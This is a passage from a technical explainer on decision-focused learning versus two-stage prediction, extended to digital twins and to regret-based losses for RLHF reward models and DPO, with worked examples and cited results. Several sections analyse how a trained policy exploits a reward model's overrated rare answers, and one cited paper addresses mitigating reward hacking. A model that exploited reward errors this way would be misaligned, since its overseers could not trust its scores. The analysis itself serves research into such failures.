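| 6 | Perturbed solver | Also behind SPO+, I-MLE and the quadratic penalty |
| 8 | Perturbed solver | Behind nine of the ten methods |

On portfolios, however, the perturbed solver had higher regret than two-stage training, as did I-MLE, the quadratic penalty and one other method. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these methods, designed for linear constraints, don't suit the portfolio problem's quadratic risk limit. SPO+ beat two-stage training slightly at every degree except degree 1. At degree 16, some ranking losses, which train the predictor to order a stored set of possible decisions by true value, did even better. One of these losses was also the only method to do worse than two-stage training on routes at degree 8. Knowing that a predictor fits badly is therefore not enough to choose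 a loss, because a decision-focused method that works well on one problem can do worse than squared error on another.

The survey also tests a more flexible predictor, an image-recognition network that takes a map from the game Warcraft II and predicts the cost of crossing each square. A solver then finds the lowest-cost path from corner to corner. Two-stage training did significantly worse than the decision-focused methods on this problem, so the gains aren't limited to linear models. Two of the ten methods were too slow to run on it.

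Two-stage training got some help in these comparisons from how its settings were chosen. Mandi and colleagues chose every method's settings, such as the learning rate, by regret on validation data, and Elmachtoub and Grigas chose the regularization in the route problem the same way. A team that both trained its predictor and chose its settings for accuracy might see a larger advantage for decision-trained predictors.

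### When the model class contains the truth

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that two-stage training can need much less data when the model class contains the truth. Their example translates into a choice between two routes. Route 1 takes 10 + Y minutes and route 2 takes 10 − Y, so route 1 is the better choice when Y is negative on average. The average of Y equals a traffic index x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The model predicts

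$$\hat y = x - \theta$$

and training has to find only the shift θ, whose true value is 0. The driver switches routes at x = θ, so an error in θ costs time only when x falls between 0 and θ. Averaged over all trips, the loss is θ²/2 minutes.

Two-stage training estimates θ by averaging x − Y over all records. If Y has a standard deviation of 1 minute, the expected regret with n records is 1/(2n) minutes, or 0.005 minutes with 100 records.

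Decision-focused training instead picks the θ whose route choices would have taken the least time in the records. A small change in θ affects the choice only for records with x close to θ, so the other records help little in estimating it precisely. In 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes n, Hu and colleagues found that regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3) with decision-focused training and to 1/n with two-stage training. Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes about 30 times as many records with decision-focused training, compared with ten times as many with two-stage training.

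An example without noise shows why. Suppose there are two records, with Y = −0.3 at x = −0.3 and Y = 0.2 at x = 0.2. Two-stage training needs only one of them to find that θ = 0. But every θ between −0.3 and 0.2 gives the right route for both records, so decision-focused training has no basis for choosing among them. If it picks −0.3, the driver loses 0.045 minutes on an average trip.

The size of this advantage depends on how often the two best decisions are nearly tied. Suppose the chance that they differ by less than a small amount δ is proportional to δ^α. Hu and colleagues prove that regret then shrinks at least as fast as these rates, ignoring logarithmic factors:

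$$\text{two-stage: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{decision-focused: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$$

In the route example, α is 1, which gives the rates in the simulations. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√n. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than the second one if it assumes only that the best decision rule is in its class. Two-stage training avoids this limit by making the stronger assumption that the class contains the true costs.

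The theorems apply to exact minimization of regret on the training data, which is rarely practical, so Hu and colleagues used SPO+ in their experiments. On a similar 5-by-5 grid whose true costs followed a degree-5 polynomial, two-stage training beat SPO+ when the model was correctly specified but did worse when the model was linear.

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion for decisions with nonlinear costs, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. They prove that, with a correct model class and enough data, two-stage training is no more likely than decision-focused training to exceed any given amount of regret.

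The proof uses the fact that, close to the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters. The method with the most precise parameter estimates therefore has the lowest regret. With large samples, that method is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, because the variance of its estimates reaches a theoretical minimum called the Cramér–Rao bound. Decision-focused training estimates the same parameters by a different criterion and can't be more precise.

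### When it doesn't

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the order of the two methods reverses when the model class doesn't contain the truth. With unlimited data, two-stage training finds the model in the class that fits the data best, while decision-focused training finds the one whose decisions have the lowest regret. The second model's regret therefore can't be higher than the first's, and if it is lower, more data won't remove the difference.

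Suppose we change the route example so that Y still averages x when x is negative, but averages 3x when x is positive. Route 1 is still better exactly when x is negative, so the driver should still switch at 0. Least squares raises the whole line by 0.5 to fit the higher values on the right, which sets θ to −0.5. The driver then takes route 2 for every x between −0.5 and 0, even though route 1 is faster. This adds an average of 0.125 minutes per trip, 25 times the regret from noise with 100 records in the original example, and more records would not remove it. Decision-focused training approaches θ = 0 and zero regret, although its line fits the data worse.

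For a finite dataset, the result depends on the size of the misfit relative to the noise. In the route example, a misfit that shifts θ by s adds s²/2 to two-stage regret, while noise adds 1/(2n). These are equal when s is 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 records and 0.01 with 10,000, so the same misfit matters more as data accumulate.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods in the general case: two-stage training, decision-focused training, and a method that uses no predictor and picks the decision that would have performed best on past data. When the misfit is small compared with 1/√n, two-stage training has the lowest regret, followed by decision-focused training and then the method without a predictor. When the misfit is large compared with 1/√n, the order reverses. When misfit and noise are about equal, two-stage training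 has the lowest variance but the highest bias, and any of the three methods can have the lowest regret.

Another way to deal with misfit is to use a better predictor. In the modified route example, least squares with a free slope moves the switching point from −0.5 to −0.25 and cuts the average loss to about 0.03 minutes. Letting the line bend at 0 removes the loss. Hu and colleagues replaced the linear model on the grid with a kernel model, which can approximate a wide range of curves. Two-stage regret then fell towards zero and was only slightly higher than with the correct formula, while SPO+ had higher regret with the same kernel model. The comparison isn't quite even, because training the kernel model with SPO+ was so slow that they switched to a less exact algorithm above 500 examples. But SPO+ with a linear model could still make poor decisions, though better ones than least squares.

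Elmachtoub and Grigas's random forests needed 5,000 examples to match a linear SPO+ model, while Hu and colleagues' kernel model did well with at most 1,000. A flexible predictor can replace decision-focused training only if it has enough training data, and the amount needed depends on the predictor and the problem.

### Models of an environment

Model-based reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem. Its predictor is a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Developers train or compare policies inside this model instead of in the real environment. They want a good policy, but they usually fit the model to predict single steps accurately. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch.

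*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) uses two simulators of a diabetes patient to illustrate how a less accurate predictor can lead to a better decision. Three treatment plans are ranked by how long they keep blood glucose in a healthy range, and the best one adapts the insulin dose. The simulator with the lower squared error ranks this plan last. The other simulator has larger errors but ranks it first, because it correctly predicts when glucose enters and leaves the healthy range.

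Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model for its intended use. Policy-aware methods focus on the states that the current policy visits, while value-aware methods focus on the errors that change a policy's estimated value. VaGraM, a value-aware method, weights each squared error by how sharply the value changes with the predicted state. If a small change in blood pressure alters a patient's prospects and a small change in hair length doesn't, the model learns to predict blood pressure. Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they give the same values for the policies and value functions of interest, even if they predict different states.

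Decision-focused learning has also been used to predict the parameters of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an environment in which each action affects later states (Wang et al., 2021). Amad and van der Schaar note that such methods generally have to differentiate through the search for the best policy, which limits how complex the models and policies can be.

### Ranking policies with a digital twin

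Amad and van der Schaar avoid that step by training the model to rank a fixed set of policies. Their models are digital twins, simulators that help people choose between plans for a real system, such as treatments for a patient. The true value of each policy is unknown, so they first estimate it from recorded data with fitted Q-evaluation. This method learns how much reward a policy would go on to collect from each state and action, without simulating the states in between. They then train the twin on a mixture of ordinary prediction loss and the ranking loss

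$$1 - \text{average over pairs of } \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right)\tanh\left(\frac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\right)$$

where Δ is the estimated difference in value between policies i and j, and Δ̂ is the difference in the twin's simulations. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the loss is low when the two differences have the same sign. It also gives little weight to pairs that hardly differ. With α = 1, a pair with a difference of 0.1 counts about a tenth as much as a pair with a difference of 3.

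If the model class doesn't contain the true system, the most accurate twin provably ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward function. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with the rewards and policies people care about, so the case for training twins for decisions depends on the experiments.

In one toy system, an action a changes the state by a − a³ on average, and a higher state is better. The model of this system can only be a straight line through zero. The recorded actions range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the cubic term dominates for the larger ones, so least squares gives a slope of about −0.35. But the three policies being compared always take the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, respectively. In this range, higher actions lead to higher states, so the least-squares model ranks the policies in reverse order. Training on the ranking instead gives a line with a positive slope,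 which fits the full dataset worse but ranks the policies correctly.

The main test used six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk. For each task, the twins had to rank six policies from different stages of a training run. Amad and van der Schaar trained five kinds of neural network with and without the ranking loss, ten times each. On average:

| | Prediction loss only | With ranking loss |
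|---|---|---|
| Regret from choosing the twin's top policy | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mean squared error of predicted states | 1.21 | 1.41 |

Regret fell by 54% while squared error rose by 17%. The networks may have been flexible enough to represent the true system, so the benefit isn't limited to models that clearly can't.

VaGraM, the value-aware method, did much worse, with higher regret than ordinary prediction training on all six tasks. The test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. Its designers meant it for learning a policy with access to the real environment, but Amad and van der Schaar adapted it to a fixed dataset. They also compared it with the best of the five ordinary networks for each task. Still, the result suggests that a loss designed to help one use of a model may not help another, even when both involve the value of policies.

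### Conditions that favour decision-focused training

The predictor's errors must change decisions. Lan and colleagues show that misfit in some directions has almost no effect on the decision. An error that is the same for both routes, for instance, doesn't change which one is chosen. Before changing the loss, one can train a more flexible predictor for accuracy and see whether regret falls.

Limited capacity makes harmful errors more likely, because the predictor can't represent everything in the data. Amad and van der Schaar built a system with two independent parts, one that varied widely and one that varied little but determined the reward. Their predictor had to pass all its information through a single neuron. When trained on squared error, it used that neuron mostly for the part that varied widely, and it identified the better of two policies in only 20% of runs. When trained with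 the ranking loss and the true policy values, it identified the better policy in every run.

The predictions should also have one main use that stays the same. Hu and colleagues point out that people can reuse accurate predictions when the constraints change, or examine them before deciding whether to follow the solver's advice. A predictor trained for one decision may mislead them in both cases. A moderate change in the options can be harmless, though. In a simulation of cancer treatment, Amad and van der Schaar trained a twin to rank five treatment plans and tested it on 11 new policies. Its regret was 49, compared with 96 for a twin trained only on prediction. The patient simulator and the reward were the same in training and testing, so the test didn't show the effect of changing the goal.

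Finally, decision-focused training needs enough reliable data on which decisions are good. Mandi and colleagues describe a project that learned drivers' preferred delivery routes from fewer than 200 examples. It had no advantage there, and the project's researchers blamed the shortage of data. Studies with electricity prices had better results. Sang and colleagues (2022), for example, reported lower regret when they used SPO to train price forecasts for scheduling energy storage. Prices suit the method because the market eventually publishes all of them, so developers can work out what any schedule would have earned.

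When nobody can observe the value of the alternatives, training depends on estimates. Amad and van der Schaar's twins learned their rankings from fitted Q-evaluation, which can also choose a policy by itself. The best twin for each task had lower regret than fitted Q-evaluation on three of the six tasks and higher on the other three. In the task with the most complex robot, fitted Q-evaluation picked the best policy every time, while the twin had a regret of 1.64. The twin's main advantage is that people can inspect how each plan unfolds in simulation. A team that only wanted to pick the best policy might do just as well with the value estimates alone.

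## What a decision-based loss for reward models would be

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) treats RLHF as a predict-then-optimize problem, in which the reward model's predictions lead to a decision, the trained policy.

The equivalent of Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO loss for a reward model is the value lost by training the policy on the model's scores instead of the true reward. This loss has a short formula if the policy exactly solves the KL-penalized objective. The derivation below is a thought experiment about that ideal case, though several papers state parts of it.

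### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt, let the value of a policy be its average true reward minus the KL penalty:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Unlike regret in true reward alone, regret in V can't be negative, because the policy trained on the true reward has the highest V by definition. That policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z^*}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r^*(y)/\beta}$$

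where Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r^*(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z^*$$

Putting this into the formula for V cancels the starting policy and leaves

$$V(\pi) = \beta\log Z^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The highest possible value is therefore β log Z*, and the regret of any policy is

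$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity, and Shi, Zhou and colleagues use it in a proof in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025).

Now let π_r be the exact solution for a reward model r, and let e(y) = r(y) − r*(y) be the error in each answer's score. The regret becomes

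$$\text{Regret}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[e] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\left[e^{-e(y)/\beta}\right]$$

(The e with an exponent is the usual constant, 2.718.) When the errors are small compared with beta, the average error cancels and the main remaining term is

$$\text{Regret}(r) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_r}(e)}{2\beta}$$

The loss is roughly the variance of the reward error over the answers the trained policy gives, divided by twice beta. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) bound regret by the same kind of variance, measured under a policy between π_r and π*. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds regret using the squared error under the trained policy, for reward estimates that are never below the true reward.

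Because variance is quadratic in the errors, halving every error cuts regret to about a quarter. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that the number of labels needed to reach a small regret ε is proportional to 1/ε. Earlier analyses, which didn't use the KL penalty this way, gave 1/ε². Cutting regret to a tenth then takes about ten times as many labels, rather than a hundred times as many.

The exact formula also correctly rates reward model B above reward model A in the four-answer example, where the answers are worth 10, 4, 3 and 2. At a beta of 1, B has a regret of 1.8 and A has a regret of 3.8, even though A ranks five of the six pairs correctly and B ranks only three. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, still has a regret of 1.3 because its scores are too close together.

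### Which errors count

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the regret nor the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model could overrate every answer to a difficult maths question by five points and still train the best possible policy.

The two losses differ in how they weight the remaining errors. The slope of the exact regret with respect to one answer's score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Regret}}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{\pi_r(y)\,\left(e(y) - \bar e\right)}{\beta}$$

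where ē is the average error under the trained policy. Gradient descent lowers the scores of answers that are overrated by more than average and raises the others, in proportion to how often the trained policy gives them. Unlike the SPO loss for routes, this loss has no jumps, because the KL penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the scores. It therefore doesn't need a surrogate such as SPO+ to provide a gradient.

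Shi and colleagues write the same gradient in terms of pairs, which makes it easier to compare with Bradley–Terry. For two answers y and y′, write Δr and Δr* for the predicted and true score gaps, and σ for the function that turns a gap into a preference probability. Each pair then pushes the predicted gap towards the true one with a strength proportional to

| Loss | Weight of the pair | Size of the error |
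|---|---|---|
| Decision-based | How often the trained policy gives y and y′ | Δr* − Δr |
| Bradley–Terry | How often annotators compared y and y′ | σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr) |

The Bradley–Terry weights depend on how the data was collected. If annotators mostly compared answers from an older model, the loss mostly measures how well the reward model ranks the older model's answers.

The difference in the last column matters when gaps are large. Suppose two answers are equally good but the reward model puts one four points ahead. The model predicts a 98% preference when the true preference is 50%, so Bradley–Terry training corrects it strongly. If the true gap is four points and the predicted gap is eight, the true preference is 98.2% and the predicted preference is 99.97%, so the correction is 27 times weaker. The decision-based loss treats both cases as an error of four points.

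### Rare answers

Suppose that beta is 1 and the reward model gets every score right except one. The regret then depends on the size of the error and on how often the trained policy gives that answer:

| Error in the score | Probability under the trained policy | Exact regret | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too high | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 1 too high | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 10 too high | 0.69 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
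| 10 too low | 0.0001 | 1.2 | 0.005 |

The third row shows that an error on a rare answer can cause large regret, although the first two rows suggest that developers can ignore such errors. In the third row, all answers are equally good, and the starting policy gives the overrated one only once in 10,000 times. Training multiplies that answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising its probability to 0.69. With the variance measured under the starting policy, the variance formula estimates the regret at 0.005, less than a thousandth of the actual value.

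All of this regret comes from the KL penalty, since the answers are equally good. If the overrated answer were actually two points worse than the others but still scored ten points above them, average true reward would also fall by about 1.4.

A large error on a rare answer can do little harm. If an answer is ten points worse than the rest and the reward model scores it the same as them, the reward model also overrates it by ten points. But training on those scores doesn't make the policy give that answer more often, so its probability stays at 0.0001 and the regret is only 0.0009.

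In the last row of the table, one answer is ten points better than the others, but the reward model scores it the same, so the policy never learns to prefer it. The regret is 1.2, but the slope of the loss is only about 0.001 because the policy almost never produces that answer. Training on samples from the policy would rarely reveal this error, and the variance approximation doesn't capture it either.

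### Where the analogy with operations research fails

SPO+ requires the true cost of every option, but RLHF has only comparisons. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that a reward model's squared error is defined against the true reward, so developers typically can't observe it from preference labels. The decision-based loss needs only the gaps between true rewards, and in principle the Bradley–Terry formula recovers these from the share of people who prefer each answer. In practice, most pairs have only one label, which shows which answer won but not by how much.

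One approximate solution is to draw pairs from the trained policy and divide each pair's Bradley–Terry gradient by the slope of σ at the predicted gap. For small errors, this turns the difference in probabilities back into a difference in rewards. But it also adds noise. A pair with a predicted gap of zero gets a weight of 4 and one with a predicted gap of four points gets 57, so a few surprising labels can dominate training.

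*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) achieves a similar effect by choosing which answers to label. Half the time, the method draws both answers from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one from a version of the policy pushed further away from the starting policy, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. This makes wide gaps more common in the data, which offsets the flattening of σ. The paper proves that, under an idealized version of this sampling, the gradient of the preference loss points in the direction that raises the true value fastest, apart from a second-order error.

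Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a gold reward model in place of annotators. They used DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. When new labels were collected in rounds, their sampling matched the final reward of the other sampling methods with about 40% less training. It also ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and a smaller KL divergence (25 against 35). Generating each pair took about 1.5 times as much computation.

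Comparisons can also give the wrong reward gap when people disagree. Wang and colleagues take the true reward to be the average over users. Suppose half of the users prefer answer 1 by ten points and the other half prefer answer 2 by one point. The average gap is 4.5 points, but answer 1 wins only about 63% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.55 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Weighting the pairs better wouldn't recover the missing information.

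Policy training also differs from a route solver, which returns the best route for the predicted costs. Training is a long run that may stop far from the exact solution. The identity between regret and KL divergence still holds for the resulting policy, but the formula that connects this policy to the reward model's scores does not. For instance, the policy may learn slowly if its answers get nearly equal scores, a problem that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses. Without a KL penalty, the exact solution puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score, so the loss jumps when a different answer becomes the highest-scoring one, as it does when the best route changes.

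Developers could approximate the run's effect on the policy with bilevel optimization, or they could simplify the solver. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the solver, but to train a policy rather than a reward model. For each prompt, it takes a short list of answers, computes the exact KL-penalized solution over the list, and trains the policy to match it. A loss for the reward model could use the same formula, although it would measure regret only over the listed answers. In the paper's test, a 410-million-parameter policy trained on lists of two answers ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. This is preliminary evidence at best, because DPO had no reward model to learn from and the test didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers.

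In route planning, the predictions don't affect which roads exist or how long they take. A reward model also leaves each answer's true reward unchanged, but it changes which answers the policy gives, and so which errors matter. Developers can therefore collect new labels as the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues analyse a simple version in which developers label answers from the starting policy, fit a reward model, train a policy on it, label answers from that policy, and refit the reward model on all the labels. The second round of labels would expose the overrated answer in the trap, which by then makes up 69% of the policy's output. The guarantee for this method assumes that the class of reward models includes the true reward function and that the starting policy covers the possible answers well enough.

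Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and make the solver more cautious. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes steep policy gradients to steer the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate. Wang and colleagues instead choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, assuming that the errors in the scores for a prompt total at most δ. If two answers have scores of 1 and 0, the policy gives the first answer every time when δ is 1 or less, 75% of the time when δ is 2, and 60% of the time when δ is 5.

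Their practical version adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. In their experiments, the policy reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A policy that maximized its worst-case reward instead of minimizing its worst-case regret reached 0.79. Regret can therefore be useful in RLHF even if developers keep training the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss.

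Finally, the decision-based loss depends on the starting policy and beta. At a beta of 2, the overrated answer from the trap ends with a probability of 1.5%, and the regret falls from 5.7 to 0.12. A reward model trained for that beta could keep the error and then fail at a beta of 1. Developers often use one reward model for several policies, so they might have to average the loss over a range of policies and betas or combine it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Either change would lose some of the benefit of training for a specific decision.

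### DPO still fits preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It may therefore look like a way to train directly for policy quality. DPO starts from the same exact solution as the derivation above but turns it around. Any policy π is the best policy for the reward

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

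so DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it predicts the labels well. Training is ordinary supervised learning on pairs. But the loss measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts preferences, and it weights pairs by how often annotators labelled them, as reward model training does.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited labels, DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy class can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair is labelled. DPO finds the optimal policy if the policy class contains it. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs people labelled.

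In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

It can therefore make answer 1 more likely only by making answer 2, the best one, less likely. Suppose almost all the labels compare answers 1 and 3. People usually prefer answer 1, so DPO raises θ. At a beta of 1, the probability of answer 1 rises to about 67%, and the probability of answer 2 falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, even with unlimited labels whose only noise is the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model.

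RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same policy in the opposite direction. The resulting policy would give the best answer about 66% of the time and earn an average reward of 2.4. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant of DPO with extra variables that account for the part of the reward the policy can't express. In their tests on language models, the variant consistently beat DPO at matching held-out preferences.

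### When RLHF or DPO does better

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimization. They judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty, which is the value V from the derivation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
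| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | The methods tie if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

In one of their examples, the starting policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. A restricted reward model has to score answer 3 exactly halfway between answers 1 and 2. If it scores answer 1 above answer 3, it must score answer 2 below answer 3, which contradicts the labels. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. An unrestricted DPO policy learns to avoid answer 3.

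If the policy is restricted instead, DPO gets stuck. RLHF with an accurate reward model can still improve the policy by favouring one of the two good answers, which makes both the bad answer and the other good answer rarer.

The decision-based loss would help the restricted reward model in the same way that decision-focused learning helps in operations research when the predictor can't express the truth. At a beta of 0.1, the unchanged policy has a value of 0.67 and the optimal policy 0.96. Scoring answer 1 far above the other two fits the labels badly, since people like answer 2 just as much, but the resulting policy has a value of about 0.89.

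Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which labels new answers from the current policy during training, can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes are equally expressive but neither contains the truth. The new answers make the loss put more weight on what the policy currently produces. But Shi and colleagues also construct a case with a restricted policy in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with PILAF's sampling. The second-order error in Feng and colleagues' theorem can become large when the policy can't fit the rewards.

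Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a gold reward model for harmlessness. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer, and to weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak, and it also won when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The experiments used three random seeds and replaced PPO with a simpler regression loss, so they support the theory but don't show how large the differences would be in a modern RLHF run.

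With limited data, a separate reward model has another advantage. It only has to score finished answers, while a policy writes one token at a time and has to learn how each token affects the rewards it can expect later. Those expectations also depend on the starting policy, so they can be complicated even when the true reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labels, the squared error of the reward model's score gaps is at most on the order of

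$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}$$

while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. The first expression shrinks more slowly as n grows, so the proven advantage applies only while n is below roughly d²/(k log d). In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

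## What theory proves about accuracy and policy quality

The regret formula shows which errors matter once the policy has reached the exact solution. In practice, developers stop training well before that point, and they measure a reward model's errors on a fixed set of answers. For both reasons, an accurate reward model can produce a poor policy, and researchers have proved several theorems about when this happens.

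### Low average error, high regret

If a reward model's errors are small enough, regret must be small too. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* contains the main step of a proof. Let ε be the root mean squared error of the scores over answers from the starting policy, which also supplied the reward model's training data. For any policy π, the reward model's estimate of the policy's value is then off by at most C(π) times ε, where

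$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right]}$$

This coverage factor is 1 for the starting policy and grows as a policy moves towards answers that are rare in the data. The KL penalty is the same in the estimated and the true value, so it cancels from the difference between them.

A bound on regret follows. The trained policy π_r scores at least as well under the reward model as the best policy π* does. It can be worse in truth only if the reward model's estimate is wrong for at least one of the two, so regret is at most

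$$\left(C(\pi^*) + C(\pi_r)\right)\varepsilon$$

If all scores and true rewards lie within a range of ten points and beta is 1, neither factor can exceed e⁵, or about 148. Guaranteeing regret below one point would then require a root mean squared error below about 0.003 points.

That guarantee does not hold for larger errors. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates a one-in-10,000 answer by ten points, the root mean squared error is only 0.1. The trained policy's coverage factor is 69, so the upper bound on regret is 7.0, and the actual regret is 5.7.

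*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves two results for general reinforcement learning problems. If a reward model's expected error is low enough, the worst-case regret is also low. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have lower error than that and the policy that maximizes its scores can still have high regret.

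A reward model can have a low average error and still give its highest score to a bad answer that makes up a small share p of the data. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy then gives this answer every time. With a penalty of weight β, it gives the answer half the time if the answer's score leads the others by β log(1/p) points. If β is 1 and p is one in 10,000, that lead is 9.2 points and the average error is 0.0009. If p is one in 100 million, the lead is 18.4 points and the average error is 0.0000002. Fluri and colleagues also found that regularizing the policy doesn't remove the problem. If the scores have a fixed range, however, the lead is limited, so a small enough error is safe.

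This mistake would barely lower ranking accuracy, because when p is one in 10,000, the bad answer appears in about 0.02% of pairs. High test accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy, though the proof doesn't show how often real reward models contain such errors.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor choice, because training on its scores takes too long. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that a given policy produces for a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two answers drawn from the policy:

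$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher, while reward variance depends on how far apart the two scores are and how often the policy gives each answer.

Their first theorem concerns the time that policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This time is at least

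$$\text{constant}\times\left(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores, with or without a KL penalty. It covers any language model that picks each token through a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs (logits) into probabilities. The constant depends on the desired increase, beta, the maximum answer length, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters.

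The idea is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every answer. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes an answer's logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. If all the likely answers score close to the average, every logit moves slowly. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, so most of the proof goes into ruling this out. It shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

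Suppose a tabular policy starts out giving two answers equally often, and the reward model scores the better one Δ points higher. Training the policy to give the better answer 90% of the time takes time 6.6/Δ. Reducing Δ from 1 to 0.01 divides the reward variance by 10,000 and makes training take 100 times as long, although the reward model ranks the answers correctly in both cases. The theorem's lower bound grows only about 22-fold because it covers a much wider class of policies.

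### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The second theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that, for any starting tabular policy and any achievable increase in true reward, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce the increase. A reward model with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers can produce the same increase quickly, in a time inversely proportional to the starting probability of some good answer.

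The accurate model ranks the answers that the policy is likely to write in the right order but gives them almost the same score. The inaccurate one scores a good answer far above the rest and reverses the order of the others. Reward model B from the four-answer example ranks answers this way and gets three of six pairs right. With 1,000 possible answers, such a model would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly.

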